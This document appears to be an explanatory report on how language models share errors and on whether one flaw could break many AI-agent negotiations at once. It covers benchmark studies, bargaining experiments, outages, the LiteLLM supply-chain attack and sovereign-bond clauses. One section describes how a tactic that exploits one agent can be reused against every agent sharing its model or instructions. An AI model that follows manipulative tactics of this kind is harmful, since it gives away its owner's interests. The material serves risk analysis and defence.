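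Part of the accuracy effect may come from the questions, because the few questions a strong model still gets wrong may mostly be ones with a very tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

Models from different companies can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought both would have got practically the same mistakes from each. Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between the two.

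### Independent programmers, same hard cases

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate people write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. The method works best if the programs fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do, using 27 programs written independently by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Most of the programs failed very rarely, but in 1,255 of a million test cases at least two failed together, far more than expected if failures were independent.

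A few inputs that are hard for every program are enough to make programs fail together more often than chance would predict. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, that each program independently fails on a tenth of those, and that no program fails on anything else. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two given programs would fail together once in a million inputs, but here they do so once in 10,000. The students shared no code, only a specification and a problem. Language models from different companies have more in common than that, since their training data overlap.

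### When every model fails at once

When many firms are involved, comparing models in pairs shows only part of the risk. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of mid-2026. Every model was wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent. Chen also calculated an expected rate of 2.3 per cent from each model's error rate and the correlation between every pair. The actual and expected rates matched for two models, and the gap between them widened as more models were added.

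Comparing models two at a time can hide how often they all fail together. For example, three models might answer four questions in two different ways. In the first case, all three fail question 1, and each also fails a different question alone. In the second, each pair of models fails a different question together, and no model fails question 4. Every pairwise statistic is the same in both cases, because each model fails two questions and any two models share exactly one failure. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

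Chen explains the excess with a simple model. With probability *π* a question defeats everyone, and otherwise each of *m* models fails independently with probability *α*. Then

P(all fail) = *π* + (1 − *π*) × *α*ᵐ.

If *π* is 5 per cent and *α* is 20 per cent, two models both fail 8.8 per cent of the time and ten models all fail 5.0 per cent of the time. Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first.

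Seventeen questions is a small number, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 per cent. The estimated size of the excess also depends on the statistical method. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used an unsuitable kind of correlation and found that the observed rate was 32 times the predicted one. The corrected figure is a little over twice. Still, the excess also appeared in a harder set of mathematics problems and in competitive programming, where 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63 tasks.

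Chen found that the format of the answer matters a great deal. On a set of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers, there was no question that all 52 models in the comparison got wrong. When Chen removed the options and asked the models to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions. With four options and dozens of models, somebody usually hits on the right answer, if only by luck. A negotiator choosing what to offer has no list of options, so the written answers are the closer comparison. (Chen counts any wrong answer as a failure, so models that fail together haven't necessarily made the same mistake.)

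### What a different vendor buys

Whether two models both fail depends on how often each one errs as well as on how closely their errors are related. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study two models that judge the same claims, and count a shared error when both accept a false one. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

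shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Two models with error rates of 10 and 5 per cent will both be wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases if their errors are independent. This overlap can be as high as 5 per cent if the better model is wrong only when the other is too.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families. They compared families using probes, small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its text. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared error fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but shared error rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Shared error in individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so family is a poor guide to how often a particular pair will err together.

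The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, their shared error is 9.8 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces shared error to 8.2 per cent, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15 per cent reduces it to 6.8 per cent. If the partner from the other family has an error rate of 25 per cent, switching to it reduces shared error only to 9.5 per cent, even at the lower correlation.

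Switching from a copy to a different model makes more difference. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers Fermi estimation, which means making a rough numerical estimate of something hard to look up. This is closer to negotiation than a multiple-choice exam is, because an agent often has to estimate what something is worth. In the first of four sets of questions, the error correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the shared error, since removing the 5.5 per cent of questions that an audit flagged barely changed it.

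The table compares the two kinds of switch. The studies calculate correlation differently, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Switch | Error correlation before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From a copy to a different model (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| From a copy to a different model of similar accuracy (Chen) | 0.80 | 0.42 |
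| From the same family to another, mixed subjects (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| From the same family to another, harder questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| From the same family to another, true-or-false claims (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.26 |

By a standard formula, the average of *n* equally accurate numerical estimates with correlation *ρ* is as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At the Fermi study's correlations, ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimators, and ten different models to about 1.6. In the set of questions with the lowest correlations (0.73 and 0.37), the figures are 1.3 and 2.3. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. So if ten firms switch from one shared model to ten different ones,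 they go from roughly one independent judgement to roughly two.

A buyer can do somewhat better than going by the vendor's name. Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shorten two models' answers together compared with separately. Answers that compress well together share patterns of wording and structure. After correcting for length and the mix of characters, pairs with less in common also gave fewer identical wrong answers, on all ten benchmarks. The association was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22. Differences in what the answers meant did not predict fewer shared mistakes once the researchers had taken these patterns into account. (Whether mixing models is a good remedy depends on other things too, such as what it does to agreement.)

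### Overlap that comes from the test

Some of the dependence researchers find among errors is unrelated to what the models know. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, because a model that lacks a piece of knowledge should fail every question that requires it.

No such groups were detectable when one model answered the questions repeatedly with separate random numbers for each answer. They appeared only when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. One model was copying the answer letters from those examples.

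Ali then compared 24 models on 500 multiple-choice questions. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain letters. It depended heavily on one small model from Meta, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81 per cent of the time. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions. To remove the effect of such guesses, Ali counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right in all four arrangements. The remaining pattern was barely significant, and it disappeared when Ali removed a few models, mostly near-duplicates such as two successive releases of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

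Ali's result doesn't overturn the findings of Kim and colleagues, because Ali tested whether models fail on the same questions, not whether they choose the same wrong answer. But letter preferences could also inflate the rate of identical wrong answers, since two models that favour "A" when guessing will give many of them. Letter preferences can't explain Chen's results in mathematics, where the models wrote out their answers.

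Shared prompts can also cause agents to make the same mistake outside experiments. If a software company gives thousands of customers the same template for a purchasing agent, and the template contains a misleading example, those agents may copy it just as Ali's model copied the letters. They would make the same mistake even if the model knew enough to avoid it.

### Open-ended research

Researchers have also compared AI agents on tasks without an answer key. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents make research more uniform. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, studied whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using the same data that 73 human teams had already analyzed to answer that question. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times from the same prompt, with no memory of earlier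 runs.

The copies varied in their methods. Codex's choices were about as varied as those of the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many versions of the statistical analysis per run as Codex did. Most of the estimates were close to the human ones. However, both agents departed from human practice in the same direction when they combined several survey questions into a single scale, which was the one sign of a common habit.

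The instructions had a much stronger effect on the conclusions. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded in 10 per cent of its runs that the data supported the hypothesis. When it was instructed to look for supporting results, that share rose to 90 per cent, although its estimates hardly changed. One shared instruction led most of the twenty separate analyses to the same unwarranted conclusion, even though their methods varied.

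### Trading and investment

There is little evidence from real markets. In *When AI Fails* (2026), Ballestero and colleagues cite field evidence from Cao, Wang and Yang that access to generative AI led to monoculture in cryptocurrency trading. But traders who act alike may all be responding to the same good information rather than making the same mistake. Some large groups of AI traders do share a model. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that all ran on one Qwen model and traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026.

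*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) found that AI traders in laboratory experiments relied mainly on their private information rather than following each other, although the researchers could induce them to herd. But two traders with the same model and the same news may place the same order without ever seeing each other's trades. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a simulation in which AI traders that had read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together, and more capable models acted more alike. Measures of herding exist, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the field, found no study that had applied them to live trading by AI agents, so it is unknown whether these results hold in live markets.

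Copies can also disagree when the right choice depends on what the others do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, tested this with a model of a run on a mutual fund. Suppose a fund has ten shares worth $1 each. Its assets are hard to sell quickly, so it must sell $1.50 of them for every share redeemed early. The remaining assets will grow by 20 per cent. If nobody redeems, an investor who stays gets $1.20. If three others redeem, the fund has $5.50 left for seven shares, and an investor who stays gets about 94 cents. An investor therefore does better to stay if the others stay, and to redeem if the others redeem.

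In situations like this, language-model investors with identical prompts formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some redeemed and some stayed. Simpler algorithms that learned by trial and error coordinated much better, switching together at a clear threshold. But when the fund's investment might fail completely, these algorithms redeemed together too often.

The language models did coordinate when each received its own slightly inaccurate signal of how well the fund was doing, as game theory predicts. When both outcomes are possible and everyone knows the exact facts, an investor can't work out from those facts which outcome to expect. Private signals give each investor a reason to use the same cut-off, redeeming below it and staying above it. Using the same model evidently wasn't enough to give the investors the same expectation, much as copies of Claude Opus 4.5 often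 chose opposite codes in the Cat & Dog game.

### Why benchmark errors say little about negotiations

A benchmark question has a correct answer, but whether a demand in a negotiation is a mistake depends on what the other side will accept. If two agents each demand 60 of 100 units, the demands cannot both be met, but neither is a mistake by itself, so counting wrong answers would not reveal the conflict.

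Shared errors can help two negotiators agree. Suppose a used machine is worth about $100. The buyer's agent will pay up to $10 more than its own estimate of the value, and the seller's agent will accept up to $10 less than its own. They can reach a deal as long as the seller's estimate is no more than $20 above the buyer's. If both overestimate by $30, the deal goes through at too high a price. If the seller's estimate is $15 too high and the buyer's is $15 too low, the deal fails, even though both errors are smaller. Errors shared by the two sides of a negotiation therefore help prevent breakdowns, but when many negotiations share the same errors, bad prices or breakdowns happen together. A benchmark's single figure for how similar two models' errors are can't distinguish these effects.

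Benchmarks also give every model the same question, usually once, whereas negotiating agents have different instructions and often several rounds. Their failures could therefore be more independent than they are on benchmarks, because an agent may notice and correct a mistake in the next round. But failures could also be less independent if many owners use the same template or one agent's error misleads the next.

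The bargaining experiments of Liang and Xu and of Yao and colleagues compared negotiations between copies of the same model with negotiations between different models, so they don't establish whether agents from different vendors tend to fail in the same negotiations.

A researcher could measure this by giving several vendors' agents the same set of negotiations, each against the same counterpart, and recording which ones break down. The set would have to be large. If each vendor's agents fail 1 per cent of the time, 10,000 negotiations would produce about 100 failures per vendor, and any two vendors would share only about one failure if their failures were independent. Sharing 30 would be strong evidence of a common weakness, though the researcher would still have to check whether those 30 negotiations were hard for anyone.

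## Could one flaw break many negotiations between AI agents at once?

In experiments, one flaw can make nearly every negotiation fail, even when the agents run on different companies' models. Outside experiments, single faults have affected AI services and agent software at many companies at once, but reports of those incidents don't describe failed negotiations.

### Four model families and almost no agreement

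In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had groups of five AI agents bargain over regulations in three scenarios. In the first, a financial regulator, two banks, a trade association and a public-interest group negotiate limits on banks' trading. The second is the same, except that the industry presents a united front. In the third, an electricity regulator and four groups of users and suppliers negotiate who loses power first in an emergency.

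Each negotiation lasts up to 15 turns. On each turn, one agent sees its own instructions and the last five moves, then chooses to support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave. If the parties don't settle, the regulator decides. A run counts as a compromise if at least 30 per cent of the last ten moves are concessions, from at least two agents. It also counts as an agreement if nearly all the closing moves are supportive.

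The table shows how many negotiations out of 45 ended in agreement. "Reasoning" means the provider's own setting that makes a model generate private reasoning before it answers. GPT-4.1 doesn't have this setting.

| Model family | Standard prompt | With reasoning | With a ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | – | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

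All 135 runs with reasoning ended without agreement. (When Andric later gave DeepSeek more room to reason, 2 of 45 runs succeeded.) With the ledger, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement.

The ledger is a notebook that no other agent sees. It has five headings: the agent's own concessions, the other parties' concessions, the current state of the talks, an assessment of the opponents, and the open issues. Before each move, the agent rewrites every entry in at most five sentences.

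Andric tested several other explanations for the ledger's success, mostly on the Gemini model. Longer answers, unstructured private thinking and notebooks with more general headings all failed to produce agreement. When software gave the agents a ready-made summary of who had softened and how much time remained, they only made counterproposals. The agents needed to write the notes about the negotiation themselves, though the experiment doesn't show why that matters.

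### Was the shared setup to blame?

The four families come from three companies, so a quirk of one model can't explain the result. Every family had the same instructions, the same five permitted moves and the same short view of the history, and the regulator always had the power to decide at the end. Under these conditions, GPT-5.2 never reached agreement in 90 runs without the ledger, but in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations it reached a deal every time, both with copies of itself and with rival models.

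The setup didn't make agreement impossible, though. Andric also ran simple hand-written programs in the first scenario. Programs that conceded more readily as time ran out agreed in 14 of 15 runs. Programs that usually waited for somebody else to concede never agreed, and neither did programs that always made counterproposals. The most likely explanation is that the setup requires somebody to give way first and all four families tend not to.

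These runs may not have been bargaining failures in the strict sense. The scenarios have no payoffs, so we can't check whether every party would have preferred a deal to the regulator's decision. The agents also faced no penalty for holding out. But if four firms had each bought a different model and installed the same negotiation template, their agents would have failed together in these scenarios.

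### Deals that never reached a vote

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) used games with explicit payoffs, which make missed deals easy to identify. Copies of one Qwen model represented three groups. One representative asked for a plan, another chose the single offer, and all three voted on it. If any of them voted no, every group received its fallback payoff.

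In one game, the fallback paid the groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan that paid 51, 58 and 60. The first representative, who controlled the offer, instead proposed one that paid 77, 33 and 71, and the second voted it down. Another plan, which paid 57, 47 and 50, would have given the proposer more than the requested plan and still left every group better off than the fallback.

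In all 60 games, the representative who stood to lose asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but only 6 games ended in such a deal. Two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one about half the time. When the software also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of these deals rose from 6 to 31.

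The voters made no such mistakes. Across both versions, they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and for each of the other 83, the representative who would have lost rejected it. Voting was easier, since each voter saw its own payoff with and without the deal. Still, the proposer kept making offers that a copy of itself would reject, despite the requests it received.

GPT-4.1 had a similar problem in an earlier experiment. When approval had to be unanimous, its proposers put the mutually beneficial plan to a vote in only 2 of 24 cases. Ali didn't test groups of different models, so it is unclear whether mixing them would have helped.

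### How a flaw gets past testing

A firm that tested agents like these would find that they hardly ever reached a deal, and would fix them before using them. A flaw can break negotiations that have been working only if it appears, or begins to matter, after many agents have come to depend on what they share. That could happen in at least five ways.

| Route | What the agents share | Best evidence so far |
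|---|---|---|
| An event that the convention doesn't cover | The rule for dividing gains | Conjecture |
| A tactic that works on one agent and then on the rest | The base model or its instructions | Simulations of simple games |
| An outage or a faulty update | The model provider or other supporting software | For outages, an experiment with AI negotiators; for updates, other software |
| A compromised software dependency | Supporting software | A real attack on software that agents use, with no reported effect on negotiations |
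| Loss of confidence | The expectation that others will follow the convention | Conjecture |

### An event that the rule does not cover

Suppose every agent in an industry splits the gains equally. A supplier can make a part for $30 and a manufacturer can earn $60 from it, so they settle on $45. The government then imposes a tariff of $12 a part, which the supplier must pay but may get back if a court overturns it.

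Suppliers' agents count the tariff as a cost, which brings the total cost to $42 and the equal split to $51. Manufacturers' agents expect a refund, leave the tariff out and offer $45. Any price between $42 and $60 would benefit both sides even without a refund. But if each side treats its own figure as the one the convention requires, every negotiation over that part fails on the same day.

The rule for dividing gains is at fault here because it can be interpreted in two ways. Agents without a convention would have haggled over the tariff along with everything else. Agents that share a model might all choose the same interpretation, and the deals would then go through. But the Cat & Dog game showed that a shared model doesn't guarantee this, and opposed instructions give each side a reason to prefer the interpretation that favours it.

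Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that when agents run on the same or similar models, a single edge case, unfamiliar situation or hostile input could make all of them fail together. In their invented example, five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new scheme and treat their agreement as a sign that nothing is wrong. They write about agents within one organisation, so applying the warning to agents from rival firms is an extrapolation.

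A convention could limit the damage by setting a default for cases it doesn't cover, such as keeping the last agreed price for 30 days. It could also let agents bargain freely in those cases, if they can still bargain without a convention.

### One tactic, many targets

Someone who discovers how to get good terms from one agent can try the same approach on every agent that shares its base model or uses the same set of instructions, which many owners may have copied.

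*The Clone Game*, a 2026 conference paper, shows mathematically that a population of agents can do perfectly by the usual measures and still share a weakness. Suppose everyone gains when all agents choose the same action, and they all do. The total payoff is as high as possible, no agent could gain by switching on its own, and none would have done better in hindsight by sticking to a different action. But anyone who finds a way to exploit that action can use it against every agent.

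The paper measures this exposure by *collision* and proves that, when an exploit works only against a particular action, collision equals the expected rate at which the exploit transfers to another agent. If 70 per cent of a large population chooses one action and 30 per cent another, an exploit that works on one randomly chosen agent will work on a second with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent. Ballestero and colleagues calculated the agreement rate in the same way when models named cities. An attacker who targets the more common action from the start would succeed 70 per cent of the time.

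The paper also proposes a learning method that gives agents a bonus for choosing actions few others choose. Across six simple games, attacks succeeded 47 per cent of the time on average, down from 61 per cent with a standard learning method, and agents kept 94 per cent of the standard method's total payoff. The learners were algorithms choosing from a short list of actions, not language models, and the exploits were assumptions of the model. Unusual actions may also reduce payoffs more in bargaining, where an agent that makes an unusual demand can lose the whole deal.

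Language models have bargaining habits that others could exploit. Qwen3-Max, for example, tends to let the buyer lead when it is selling. A buyer that discovered this in one sale could expect to exploit it again with the next seller using that model.

At first, the agents would still reach deals, but on bad terms. Deals would start to fail when owners noticed and reacted, for example by withdrawing their agents or telling them to refuse any offer that resembled the tactic. Honest partners who make similar offers would then lose deals too.

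A limit outside the model can contain the loss. If a separate program rejects any price below cost, such a deal will fail even if an opponent persuades the agent to accept it. Owners can also vary their instructions, so an opponent has to find a new approach for each agent.

### Outages and updates

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) pointed out that outages are common but that all three services rarely fail together. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. The companies had restored service by early afternoon on the US East Coast. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*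 reports that Grok's outage was the longest, at 3 hours and 37 minutes.

Nobody had confirmed a common cause, so the timing may have been a coincidence. But SpaceXAI also apologised to its "compute partners", which suggests that other companies' systems relied on the same site. Firms that buy from different AI vendors can still depend on the same site without knowing it.

An outage stops a negotiation even if it affects only one side. Suppose one provider runs 40 per cent of all agents and pairs form at random. Neither agent depends on that provider in 0.6² = 36 per cent of pairs, so an outage interrupts the other 64 per cent of negotiations. Most agents will be able to resume when service returns. Those whose deadlines pass during the outage may lose their deals, especially if the other side's software treats silence as a refusal.

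A single fault has already disrupted many AI negotiations at once in an experiment. When Andric first tried to run GPT-5.2 on the electricity scenario, the provider returned an error on every turn of all 45 negotiations. The software entered "oppose" for each missing move, so all 45 appeared to have ended without agreement. Only the software's log of where each move came from distinguished these results from genuine failures to agree. The log exposed the problem, and a rerun replaced the results.

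A protocol can reduce the harm by recording "no response" separately from "no" and extending the deadline when a provider is down. A backup model helps if it runs on separate infrastructure.

Faulty updates can spread just as widely. Samaa TV's *Cloudflare's biggest failure since 2019* describes how a change to database permissions at Cloudflare, which handles about a fifth of the world's web traffic, caused a widespread failure in November 2025. The damage from a faulty update to a bargaining agent could be less obvious, because the agent would still run but ask for different terms.

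Suppose that all agents demand 50 of 100 units at the same time, and an update makes them demand 60. Every negotiation that involves an updated agent then fails. If a tenth of agents have the update, 19 per cent of negotiations fail (1 − 0.9²), and if every agent has it, all of them fail. A gradual release is the right protection. If the developer updates 1 per cent of agents first, it will see that those agents never reach a deal and can stop the release.

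A gradual release can do harm, however, if the update replaces one workable convention with another. In the warehouse example, a fraction *p*(1 − *p*) of negotiations break down when a share *p* of agents has switched, so a steady rollout from none to all would cause an average of one sixth of negotiations to fail while it lasted. If every agent switched at the same agreed time, none would fail for this reason. A small pilot would also be misleading, because its failures would disappear once everyone had switched.

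### A compromised library

In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a software library that gives programs a common way to use models from many companies. Several of the people involved have published first-hand accounts. The attack happened in steps:

1. LiteLLM's developers ran a security scanner called Trivy whenever they prepared a release. They hadn't fixed which version of Trivy to use, so their system ran a compromised one.
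2. The scanner ran in the same environment as the release tools, where long-lasting passwords were available to it. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identify this shared environment, the stored passwords and the unfixed version as the three main causes. (They are LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer.)
3. On 24 March, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two false versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software.
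4. Computers that automatically installed the newest version received the malicious code. It searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers.

The accounts differ on how long the false versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads.

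Many programs were exposed even though their owners had not chosen LiteLLM, because other software they used depended on it. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that listed LiteLLM as a dependency, and 88 per cent of them would have accepted a false version. According to LiteLLM, agent frameworks and MCP servers were among the software that could have installed it.

A library like this one sits between the agents and their models, so two firms could use different vendors' models, different instructions and different bargaining rules and still have the same compromised code. None of these accounts reports any effect on negotiations. But a thief with an agent's credentials might be able to read its owner's private limits or send offers in its name. Owners who suspected this would have good reason to pause their agents until they had changed every password, and those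 pauses alone would interrupt many negotiations.

Some users were safe because they had fixed the version they installed, including customers running LiteLLM's official packaged server. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations had been fetching the latest version each time. It recommends fixing the version, known as locking, and also a *cooldown*, which means waiting a few days before installing a new release. A cooldown delays urgent security fixes unless the owner makes an exception for them, and it works only if someone examines the new release while everyone else waits.

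### When agents stop trusting the convention

A convention can also fail when none of the software is faulty, because doubt about what others will do is enough to undo it.

Suppose that agents have always asked for 50 of 100 units, and word spreads that some now ask for 60. An agent that asks for 50 gets nothing if its partner asks for 60. If it asks for 40, it gets 40 either way. Asking for 40 is therefore better if the agent thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that its partner will ask for 60, since an 80 per cent chance of getting 50 is worth 40 on average.

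Once agents expect others to give way, asking for 60 becomes attractive. The population can then settle with two thirds of agents asking for 40 and one third asking for 60. Both demands earn 40 on average, because an agent asking for 60 succeeds two times in three. One negotiation in nine fails, and many others leave 20 units unclaimed, so the average pair gets 80 units instead of 100. An agent that went back to asking for 50 would earn only 33 on average, so no agent can restore the old convention alone.

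The loss can be larger. If the demands are 30 and 70 instead, the same reasoning gives a state where a third of negotiations fail and the average pair gets 60 units. The agents have lost their focal point, and the payoffs don't determine which of these states they will reach, or whether they will reach either.

This calculation is about ideal agents, and researchers have not yet tested it on AI agents that bargain. The closest evidence comes from Anand and colleagues' simulated fund investors and from the naming game, where committed minorities overturned conventions.

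The agents need a new expectation that they can all adopt at once. A second convention agreed in advance could supply it, as could an announcement that every agent sees and knows the others have seen. Letting one side move first would also help, though the other side would probably get a worse deal.

### Can people repair the flaw before it spreads?

Someone may notice the first failures and fix the cause. Shared components make this easier in one respect, because one repair can reach everyone. Two small changes to what the agents wrote or read, the ledger and the display of how many groups would gain, each turned widespread failure into frequent agreement.

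The LiteLLM attack gives the reply some support. PyPI received 13 user reports and removed the false versions the same day. An engineer at FutureSearch (2026) found the attack while using an AI coding agent to investigate a frozen laptop, and argues that AI tools let people without security training raise the alarm much faster than before.

But the laptop froze because of a mistake in the malicious code, which kept starting new copies of itself until the machine ran out of capacity. Better-written code might have gone unnoticed for longer. PyPI received the first report 79 minutes after the upload. If downloads came at a steady rate, there had been about 60,000 by then.

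A flaw that makes negotiations fail may be harder to recognise than one that freezes a computer, because some negotiations fail anyway. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek's agents in Andric's electricity scenario softened their positions in 93 per cent of runs, and no two runs followed the same course. Someone who read a few transcripts would have seen lively bargaining that happened to fail, and would have needed the full set of results to see that it failed every time.

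A single firm may have too few results to see a pattern. If 1 per cent of negotiations normally fail and a new flaw raises this to 3 per cent, a firm with 100 negotiations a month would expect three failures instead of one. But it would see three or more in about one month in 12 even without the flaw. If 100 such firms pooled their records, they would see about 300 failures instead of 100, which is too large a rise to put down to chance. Rivals may not want to share those records, however, because they reveal something about how each firm bargains.

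Testing in stages can catch some flaws while their effects are still limited. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with simulations, then running isolated tests, then a small pilot, and finally full use with monitoring. They caution that testing one agent in isolation can miss weaknesses that many agents share.

The reply works better when a flaw reaches agents one after another than when it reaches them all together. A tactic has to move from target to target, and a developer can release an update slowly, so there is time to warn owners whose agents haven't been affected yet. An outage, or a tariff that takes effect everywhere at midnight, leaves no time for a warning, so the protection has to be in place beforehand.

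A warning that a bargaining convention has a flaw can also do harm. Each agent's best response depends on how the others will respond, so unless the warning names a replacement, it may create the doubt that makes the convention collapse. LiteLLM users did not have this problem, because PyPI could tell them exactly which versions to remove, and they could go back to an older one without waiting to see what anyone else did.

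## Has a flaw in a shared standard disrupted many agreements before?

A flaw in a shared standard has disrupted many agreements at least twice. A clause found in nearly all government bonds stopped Argentina from paying creditors who had already settled with it, and the loss of one shared piece of code froze the money in 587 cryptocurrency wallets. Flaws in the web language PHP threatened far more users in October 2026 but did limited damage. None of these cases involved AI negotiators, and the damage fell mostly on agreements people had already made rather than on talks still in progress.

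### A clause that few lawyers could explain

*Pari passu* is Latin for "on equal footing", and a pari passu clause in a government bond states how the bond ranks against the government's other debts. The law firm Shearman & Sterling (2012) described the clause as "virtually universal" in government bonds and said it had long been ill-defined. The first sentence of Argentina's clause put the bonds on an equal footing with one another. The second required Argentina to rank its obligations under the bonds "at least equally" with its other foreign debt (quoted in the National Law Review).

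The second sentence has two natural readings. It may be only about legal rank, so that Argentina can't pass a law putting other creditors first, or it may be about payment, so that Argentina can't pay other creditors while leaving these ones unpaid. A government that pays everybody satisfies both readings, which helps explain how the ambiguity lasted for over a century.

Sharing the clause saved a great deal of work, because lawyers didn't have to draft it afresh and buyers didn't have to study it in every new bond. *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, a book by the law professors Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott, takes its title from a lawyer's remark at the start of its first chapter. The lawyer's firm had a computer program that let a junior colleague produce a bond contract in three and a half minutes. The lawyer explained that nobody paid much attention to small details because a firm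 that did so couldn't stay competitive.

Gulati and Scott drew on more than 200 interviews. Most of the practitioners who drafted these contracts could not coherently explain where the clause came from or what it meant, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship.

They had also been warned in 2000, when a Brussels court adopted the payment reading and blocked a payment by Peru to its other creditors. Peru paid the fund that had sued, Elliott Associates, to avoid a default. In theory, as the abstract of *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* explains, lawyers should respond to such a misreading by rewriting the clause, since the next court might misread it too. But lawyers made almost no attempt to clarify it in the great majority of later contracts, according to the book's description on Private Law Theory's *Gulati and Scott, The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*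 (2024).

Firms may have kept the clause partly because none wanted to move first. Buyers might suspect a problem with a bond that used unfamiliar wording, and a creditor could cite the new wording as evidence that the old wording had meant something else. A firm that kept the usual clause could at least point out that everyone else had kept it. *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* (2014) disputes Gulati and Scott's explanation for this inertia and offers another, so the cause is less certain than the inertia itself.

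### Creditors who had already settled

Argentina defaulted in 2001. In 2005 and 2010 it offered to exchange the old bonds for new ones worth much less, and holders of more than 90% of the debt accepted. Argentina paid these bondholders on schedule and paid the holdouts nothing. A group of holdouts, including the Elliott affiliate NML Capital, sued in New York for $1.33 billion (Jones Day, *In Brief*, 2012). They used the tactic that had worked against Peru, whose debt contained much the same clause.

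The district court ruled that Argentina had broken the clause, and an appeals court agreed in October 2012. According to Midpage's summary of the opinion, *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina*, the judges took the clause's first sentence to forbid formally ranking the old bonds below other debt, and the second to forbid giving other debt priority in payment.

The remedy was "ratable payment". Whenever Argentina paid the exchange bondholders some percentage of what was due to them, it had to pay the plaintiffs the same percentage of what was due to them. Exchange bondholders were due only their next instalment, while the plaintiffs, whose bonds were in default, were due everything. If Argentina paid a $100 million instalment in full, it also had to pay the plaintiffs their whole $1.33 billion. Financier Worldwide's *The pari passu clause as applied in Argentina sovereign bonds litigation*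 (2013) adds that Argentina had to pay the plaintiffs before the exchange bondholders or at the same time.

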